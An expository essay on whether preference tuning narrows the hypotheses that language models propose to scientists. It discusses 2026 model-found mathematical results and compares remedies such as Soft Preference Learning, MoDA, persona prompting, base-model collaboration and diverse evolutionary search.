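Scientists rarely use base models, so the record contains no comparison group that used models without preference tuning. A funder could create one by randomly assigning volunteer applicants a version of a model from either just before or just after preference tuning, and could then compare their proposals.

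### A discovery that went against the consensus

The models of 2026 have made some very large discoveries, which is evidence that post-training has not badly damaged their ability to find new ideas.

3-SAT is a logic problem. Given a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", the task is to decide whether any assignment of true and false to the n variables satisfies all of them. Trying every assignment takes 2ⁿ steps. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes a 1985 method that takes about 1.618ⁿ. For 100 variables, that reduces about 10³⁰ steps to about 10²¹, but the number still grows exponentially. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, states that exponential growth is unavoidable because, for some c greater than 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs 2^(cn) steps in the worst case.

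In October 2026, models at OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the hypothesis by finding an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n. Both companies also produced proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that researchers had used the hypothesis to derive many other results about which problems are hard. Those results have lost their support, although they may still be true.

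The discovery has no practical use so far. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search for any problem with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. But the discovery overturned an assumption that specialists had built on for 27 years. Bisht and colleagues argue that a model trained on the published literature is unlikely to contradict that literature. They exempt mathematics from this argument, and OpenAI's result suggests that the exemption is correct.

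One discovery can't show that preference tuning does no harm, because the claim is that communities discover less than they could, and nobody knows what a differently trained model would have found. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) credits "an internal research Claude model", but its statement on the origin of the result doesn't describe the model's post-training. The model presumably had some, since a base model would be unlikely to pursue a long task unaided. Still, the result is strong evidence that any narrowing still allows major discoveries, at least in mathematics.

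### Did the two models take the same route?

According to Anthropic, Claude found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, writing 14 million tokens, and OpenAI's model worked independently at about the same time. If premise 3 is right that models from different companies reason similarly, their proofs might be similar too.

In outline, they are. Both algorithms are deterministic, meaning they make no random choices, and both count all the satisfying assignments instead of only checking whether one exists. Both models' success is notable because counting is the harder problem.

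The details are less clear. Cook quotes Shiva Kintali, who wrote a simplified version of OpenAI's proof and lists its ingredients as "sparsification, bounded occurrences, spectral replacement, and rational interpolation". The first two limit the number of conditions and how often each variable appears in them. Anthropic's bibliography includes three works on octonions, an eight-dimensional number system, and several on tensors, many-dimensional tables of numbers. Anthropic's proof may therefore use different algebra, but a bibliography is weak evidence of how a proof works, and the two papers may share their central idea.

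Narrower hypotheses hardly matter for this problem, because one valid proof is enough. A second proof by the same route would add little. People also found different proofs afterwards. Kintali and Ryan O'Donnell posted simpler ones within days, and another appeared a month later, described in Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

### When checking is cheap

The models also didn't have to choose a hypothesis, because Impagliazzo and Paturi had stated it in 1999 and the only question was whether it was true. A chemist looking for an electrolyte has to pick one hypothesis out of thousands, and that is the step where a narrow model could do harm.

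Mathematicians can also be wrong very often and still make progress. Anthropic reports that a staff member who is not a mathematician asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Claude tried 650 ideas, which all failed. Asked to try again, it coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half, ran thousands of numerical checks and found a new lower bound. OpenAI used even more computation for its result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. The Next Web's *The mathematicians published machine-checkable proofs* puts it at about 10,000 agents over 88 hours, or roughly a century of work for a single agent. By comparison, a chemist running one three-month test at a time would need about 162 years to try 650 ideas.

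When testing a proposal takes little time or money, researchers can make up for a narrow range of proposals by testing more of them. In the earlier hypothetical example, where tuning cuts the right idea's share of a model's proposals from 5 to 0.5 per cent, they would have to test 200 proposals on average to find it, instead of 20.

| Time per test | Right idea in 5% of proposals | Right idea in 0.5% of proposals |
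|---|---|---|
| One minute | 20 minutes | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| Three months | 5 years | 50 years |

The mathematician would barely notice the difference, while the chemist might retire before finding the material.

Quick testing helps only if the model keeps proposing different ideas, because researchers can't test an idea the model never proposes. Si and colleagues' model converged on two themes even though its ideas were quick to test.

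The reliability of a test matters as well as its cost. A proof checker returns an error if a proof fails, and any proof it accepts is correct, though somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended claim, as Szeider did for OpenAI's proof. Laboratory tests are less reliable. If one material in a hundred works, and a test wrongly reports success for 5 per cent of the others, testing all hundred will produce about five false successes and at most one real one.

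A surprising measurement also needs interpretation, because it could come from a contaminated sample or from a real discovery, such as Shechtman's five-fold symmetry. Bisht and colleagues cite simulations by Ding and Li in which language models extended known results but consistently failed to detect anomalies that should have led them to abandon a hypothesis. A chemist advised by a model with this weakness has to correct it without anything like the proof checkers available in mathematics.

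The evidence from experimental science is more modest. Bisht and colleagues mention an AI system, described by Ghareeb and colleagues in 2025, that proposed a drug candidate for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of sight loss. This is a real contribution to a field where tests are slow. But people had specified the problem, supplied the data and decided what would count as success, so the system searched a range they had already narrowed. A drug candidate also needs years of clinical trials before anyone knows whether it helps patients.

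The studies that found narrowing and the most impressive discoveries come from different parts of science. Hao and colleagues left out mathematics and computer science, and Bao and colleagues' corpus covers only medicine and social science. The two bodies of evidence therefore don't conflict, but success at 3-SAT, a computer science problem, offers little reassurance about narrowing in electrolyte research.

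However, testing a wide range of hypotheses also takes longer when each test is slow, so the laboratories that could lose most from narrow advice have the strongest reasons to ask for it.

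## Ways to widen the range of hypotheses

A chemist whose model keeps suggesting garnets can rephrase the question, ask again or try another model, and a developer can change how the model is trained. If any of these remedies is easy to use and effective, premise 5 fails, because scientists could recover the ideas that tuning made rare. The recovered hypotheses would also have to be worth testing in a laboratory, but most evaluations of the remedies measured only how much the answers differed and how highly an automated judge scored them.

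### Changing the training

Soft Preference Learning, the remedy from Slocum and colleagues, weights the two terms of the KL penalty separately. The pull towards the reference model keeps the weight β, while the reward for entropy gets a weight of its own, α:

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − α Σ π(y) log π(y) + β Σ π(y) log π_ref(y)

Since r(y) + β log π_ref(y) equals α log[π_ref(y)^(β/α) exp(r(y)/α)], the three sums combine into one:

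J(π) = −α Σ π(y) log(π(y) / [π_ref(y)^(β/α) exp(r(y)/α)])

As with ordinary tuning, the optimum is the expression in square brackets, rescaled to add up to 1:

π\*(y) = π_ref(y)^(β/α) exp(r(y)/α) / Z

Setting α equal to β gives the ordinary optimum. If a share p of raters prefer y to the only alternative, π\*(y) is proportional to π_ref(y)^(β/α) p^(1/α). At α = 1 this becomes π_ref(y)^β p, so the model reproduces the raters' split apart from the first factor, which has no effect if the reference model gives both answers equally often and little effect if β is small.

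For example, suppose raters split 60 to 40, and the reference model gives the minority's answer only 1 per cent of the time. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the tuned model gives that answer 30 per cent of the time. Ordinary tuning with β = 1 also avoids exaggerating the majority's preference, but it stays so close to the reference model that the minority's answer appears only 0.7 per cent of the time.

The next table applies the formula to the earlier example of three electrolytes, with β fixed at 0.1.

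| | Garnet | NASICON | Neglected material | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.1 (ordinary tuning) | 0.923 | 0.075 | 0.002 | 1.33 |
| α = 0.2 | 0.748 | 0.213 | 0.039 | 1.96 |
| α = 1 | 0.429 | 0.334 | 0.237 | 2.92 |

At α = 1, the neglected material is more likely than it was under the reference model, even though the raters liked it least. That may be welcome in this example, but a real model can produce thousands of worthless answers, and a high α makes those more likely too. Slocum and colleagues found that quality fell when α was large, and that a value between ordinary tuning and α = 1 worked best.

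They tested the method on mathematics, using a model with seven billion parameters. On hard grade-school problems with 128 attempts each, the method did about 10 per cent better than DPO, and it needed only 84 attempts to match DPO's result with 128. On easy and medium problems, ordinary DPO did best.

Whether more variety helps can depend on the number of attempts. Suppose it lowers the chance of solving an easy problem from 50 to 40 per cent per attempt and raises the chance of solving a hard one from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent. With one attempt at each problem, the loss on the easy one is larger than the gain on the hard one. With a hundred attempts at each, the easy problem is almost certain to be solved either way, while the chance of solving the hard one rises from 10 to 39 per cent.

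These gains reflect more correct answers, not just more varied ones. But they depend on being able to check 128 attempts, and Slocum and colleagues did not try the method on hypotheses.

#### One model with several roles

*Forty Shades of Blue* tested its method, MoDA, on scientific tasks. MoDA adds a line to the prompt that gives the model a numbered role. During training, the model answers the same question in six roles, and a reward model scores each answer. An answer that passes a quality threshold also earns a bonus for how much it differs from the most similar of the other five. The threshold, which is based on five answers the model gave before this training, prevents answers that are merely strange from earning the bonus. When the prompt doesn't mention a role, the model gives a single answer as usual.

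The table compares MoDA with two other training methods on the same model, Qwen3-8B, with thinking mode off. *Diverse Preference Optimization* introduces DivPO, a form of DPO that favors rare good answers over common bad ones. DARLING multiplies a quality score by a diversity score. "Variety" is the Vendi score, and quality is on each benchmark's own scale.

| | HypoBench variety | HypoBench quality | PreScience variety | PreScience quality |
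|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1.91 | 4.03 | 1.94 | 4.25 |
| DivPO | 2.30 | 3.89 | 2.41 | 3.96 |
| DARLING | 2.48 | 3.44 | 4.73 | 2.33 |
| MoDA | 4.91 | 3.80 | 2.10 | 3.96 |

On HypoBench, where the task is to explain a dataset, MoDA more than doubled variety with a small loss of quality. On PreScience, where the task is to write a future paper's abstract, MoDA hardly increased variety. DARLING increased it, but quality fell by almost half. PreScience is closer to a chemist asking a model for a new project, so the weak result there matters more.

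The HypoBench gain may also be smaller than it looks, because MoDA's training rewards distance between embeddings and the Vendi score is calculated from embeddings too. The score from a separate classifier of whether answers differ rose only from 0.38 to 0.48.

In one of the paper's examples, the original model was asked for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books, and it named *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times out of six. MoDA's six roles named six different books, but four of them were *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*. These answers are more varied, but some fit the question less well, and the word "night" seems to have influenced the choice more than the books' reputations did.

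According to the paper, MoDA cannot go beyond what the original model can produce. If a model has practically stopped proposing a material, six roles may never mention it, in which case the training can't reward it.

### Asking the model differently

Most scientists can't retrain a model, but many can change its temperature, t, a setting that raises each token's probability to the power 1/t and rescales the results. A temperature above 1 makes unlikely tokens more likely. In the earlier example where tuning raised the probabilities of five materials to the power 1.9, a temperature of 1.9 would restore the original probabilities exactly if each reply were a single token.

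Raising the sampling temperature makes every token more random, and a written hypothesis has a hundred tokens or more. If each token had a 1 per cent chance of derailing the text, about 63 per cent of 100-token replies would go wrong. Soft Preference Learning avoids this problem by flattening the probabilities of whole answers rather than individual tokens, so a garbled answer stays less likely than a sensible one that the tuned model prefers.

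Experiments show the same limits. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026) report that a temperature of 1.5 made GPT-4o's ideas only marginally more diverse, and that 2.0 produced mostly garbled text. Their paper, *Examining and Addressing Barriers to Diversity in LLM-Generated Ideas*, is another version of their study of fitness products.

#### Asking for a list

Zhang and colleagues, who described typicality bias, propose verbalized sampling. The user asks the model for several answers at once, each with a probability. A list of five electrolytes can include the neglected one even if the model would name it in only 0.8 per cent of single answers.

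The laboratory still has to choose from the list. If fifty laboratories receive the same list and all test the first entry, the field gains nothing from the other entries. If each laboratory instead picks at random according to the stated probabilities, and the model gives the neglected material 5 per cent, the chance that at least one laboratory tests it is 92 per cent. But the model writes those probabilities as text, so they may not match the material's prospects or how often the model would otherwise name it.

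#### Personas and steps

Deng and colleagues attribute the similarity of models' ideas to two causes. The first is fixation, in which early ideas in a session constrain later ones. Fixation affected people and GPT-4o about equally. The second is that separate sessions with a model all draw on the same knowledge, whereas different people know different things.

The researchers tried a different prompt for each cause, fixation and pooled knowledge. To reduce fixation, they had GPT-4o write ten short titles, revise them to be bolder and more distinct, and only then describe the ideas. To counter pooled knowledge, they gave GPT-4o the persona of a randomly chosen ordinary person in each session. They sorted every idea by kind of fitness, psychological need and product form, and counted the combinations that appeared among 830 ideas.

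| | Different combinations |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, ordinary prompt | 83 |
| GPT-4o, steps | 152 |
| GPT-4o, personas | 193 |
| GPT-4o, personas and steps | 248 |
| People | 197 |

With both prompts together, the model's ideas covered more combinations than people's did. Among 990 ideas, personas of ordinary people produced 210 combinations and personas of famous fitness entrepreneurs produced 164, perhaps because the entrepreneurs resemble one another in the model's training text. Starting each session with a real person's first idea did not make the model's next nine ideas more diverse. A chemist who gives a model one unusual material and asks for more like it may therefore get the usual suggestions.

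This remedy takes almost no effort, but Deng and colleagues did not measure the quality of the ideas, and they leave hypothesis generation to future research. Personas may also suit consumer products unusually well. A retired politician and a software engineer want different fitness equipment, but their preferences don't affect which ceramics conduct lithium. The personas of a geologist and a glass chemist might be more useful to a battery laboratory. A description of the laboratory's own equipment and failed experiments would be better still, because it would bring the answers closer to the personalised advice that helped in Fazelpour and colleagues' simulations.

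#### Switching off the reasoning

Making the reasoning version of Olmo 3 answer without written reasoning did little to restore the variety of its answers. Karouzos and colleagues report that it also reduced accuracy, by 18 per cent on grade-school mathematics and by 32 per cent on geometry. On mathematics, the answers contradicted one another more often, but only because more of them were wrong.

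#### Bringing back the base model

A more direct remedy is to let the base model write part of the answer. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) first compared the base and tuned versions of Llama-3-8B in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*. In ten attempts at an open-ended request, the base model gave an average of 8.1 different kinds of answer, and the tuned model gave 2.6. But a reward model scored the base model's answers at 1.3 and the tuned model's at 7.6.

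BACo switches between a base model and its tuned version while generating text. In the best version of the method, the tuned model supplies punctuation and formatting. For other words, the base model takes over when the probability of its most likely next token is below a chosen threshold, which usually means that the text could continue in several ways. Raising the threshold makes the text more varied because the base model supplies more of the words.

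BACo improved diversity and quality jointly by 21.3 per cent over the best earlier methods that don't retrain the model. Four human judges found its answers more diverse than the tuned model's on 79 per cent of the prompts in one benchmark and 64 per cent of a set of chatbot requests. They also rated its answers higher for quality on both sets, although the automated quality scores were about equal.

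Of these remedies, BACo comes closest to undoing the tuning, because its alternatives come from the model as it was before post-training. It would also bring back the base model's habits, such as naming LLZO because it appears in the literature. Wang and colleagues tested BACo on stories, conversations and general requests, and checked mathematics and instruction following, but did not test it on scientific hypotheses. The method also requires both the base and tuned versions of a model, and a chemist who uses a commercial chatbot usually has access only to the tuned one.

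### Searching at several temperatures

The remedies so far produce more varied proposals but don't test them. When a computer can score proposals, a search can use the scores to pursue several promising lines at once. Si and colleagues' evolutionary search found better programs this way, though with two of the three models it soon stopped improving. *Towards Diverse Scientific Hypothesis Search with Large Language Models* (2026) attributes this kind of failure to selection, because a search that always builds on the best candidates is soon left with only their descendants.

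Its method, EvoDiverse, runs several searches in parallel at different temperatures. Temperature here controls which candidates survive, not how randomly the model picks words. In the physics formula behind the method, a candidate with score s has weight exp(s/T). If two molecules score 1.0 and 0.8, the better one has 55 times the weight of the other at T = 0.05, so the search concentrates on it. At T = 0.5 it has only 1.5 times the weight, so the search keeps developing both. Low-temperature searches refine the best candidates, while high-temperature searches explore. The searches occasionally exchange candidates, so a low-temperature search can improve an unusual molecule that a high-temperature one found.

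*Towards Diverse Scientific Hypothesis Search with Large Language Models* reports that EvoDiverse found better and more varied candidates than standard evolutionary search with the same number of evaluations, in tests on molecules, equations and algorithms. The candidates also held up under checks that required more computation. This is the best evidence that a remedy can produce varied hypotheses worth pursuing, because each candidate had to score well on the task itself, not just with a general-purpose judge.

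However, all of those checks ran on computers. An electrolyte search would need a simulation that predicts conductivity and stability well enough to guide it. The cool searches would drop any material that the simulation wrongly scored low. The hot searches might keep it for a while, but a researcher would still have to decide to make it.

### Many models instead of one

Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* that scientific breakthroughs will come from communities of AI agents that reason differently, rather than from a single superintelligent model. Agents can differ through random sampling, through prompts that give them different viewpoints, or through different training data and designs. Singer and Garzino Demo expect data and design to produce the deepest differences, because agents that differ in these ways are less likely to make the same errors.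 A model that critiques its own ideas will generally overlook whatever was missing from its training data.

They offer no experiments and rely largely on the models of Hong and Page, Zollman, and Weisberg and Muldoon, so the objections to those models apply here too. They also argue that AI agents can explore alternatives in parallel at little cost and without the friction of human teams. That is true of proposing fifty electrolytes, but the agents would still have to wait for a laboratory to make them.

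Today's commercial models probably aren't different enough to form such a community. Bisht and colleagues measured only a small gain from asking ten models instead of one, though the embedding problem makes that result uncertain. Wang and colleagues combined two tuned Llama models the same way they had combined a base model with a tuned one. On a measure of how well a method covers the range from high quality to high variety, the two tuned models scored 0.014, compared with 0.474 for the base and tuned pair. Both tuned models came from the same developer, so the experiment doesn't rule out a benefit from mixing developers.

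A model trained mainly on geology or patents might suggest battery materials that don't appear in battery papers. But training it would cost a lot, and it might be worse than a general model at everything else. Nobody knows yet whether its unusual suggestions would be worth testing.

#### When agents talk to each other

Working together can also reduce the variety of hypotheses that agents report. Suppose ten agents each independently name one electrolyte, with an 84.5 per cent chance of naming the garnet, as in the sharpened distribution used earlier. At least one of them will name something else 81 per cent of the time. But if the group votes and reports only the winner, it will report the garnet about 99 per cent of the time.

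Majority voting works well when the most common answer is right. On TruthfulQA, the most common answer is often a popular misconception, and Karouzos and colleagues found that every model was less accurate with a majority vote over 16 answers than with its single best guess. Discussion among agents doesn't necessarily widen the range of ideas. In Tang and Yang's study, a system whose agents discussed ideas in roles produced slightly less varied ideas than a single prompt did.

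Singer and Garzino Demo suggest keeping groups of agents partly separate, so that some can pursue unlikely hypotheses while others check results. This resembles Zollman's sparse networks. An easier precaution is to save every agent's proposal before discussion begins, so that a scientist can see the ones the group dropped.

#### A public register

Bisht and colleagues propose a public register of AI-generated hypotheses. In the example with fifty laboratories, the register would show that models had recommended the garnet to about 42 of them, so a funder or an ambitious chemist could choose a different material.

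A register could also preserve rare suggestions. If a model names the neglected material in 0.8 per cent of its answers, the material has a 33 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 50 queries and a 98 per cent chance in 500. The laboratory that receives the suggestion may ignore it, but a register would let every other laboratory see it.

But a register can't contain a hypothesis that no model proposes, and a long list of rare suggestions would include many that are rare because they are bad. Laboratories would also have to reveal what they were thinking of testing, which competitors might exploit.

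### The case for leaving tuning alone

Developers could reasonably decide not to change preference tuning. Most people who ask a model a question want one good answer, and tuning supplies it. Soft Preference Learning did worse than DPO on easy problems, and the Olmo 3 models that skipped supervised fine-tuning and DPO kept their variety but were much less useful. Some of the lost variety was errors. It seems wasteful to make every answer less reliable for the few questions where variety matters, when a scientist can ask for variety in the prompt or add a search afterwards.

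Human researchers are another source of variety. Laboratories differ in equipment and training, and their ideas varied before they used chatbots. A chemist could write down a few candidates before using the model to find objections, plan the tests and look up earlier attempts. In the earlier calculation, if half of fifty laboratories chose their own materials and the other half followed a narrow model, the chance that at least one laboratory tested the neglected material was 77 per cent.

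The plan's weakness is that laboratories have to carry it out, and for a single laboratory the model's first suggestion is often the sensible choice. At the NIH, heavier use of language models was even associated with a slightly better chance of funding. Funders would probably have to reward laboratories for choosing differently.

Leaving tuning alone also works only if users can still get unusual answers when they ask for them. In Dierking and colleagues' experiments, one-sided training reduced models' ability to give such answers on request, and the same loss in science would weaken every remedy that relies on prompts. But if the recognition training that restored much of this ability also works for scientific hypotheses, a developer could keep the reliable default answer and still ensure that a chemist who asks for a less popular electrolyte gets one.
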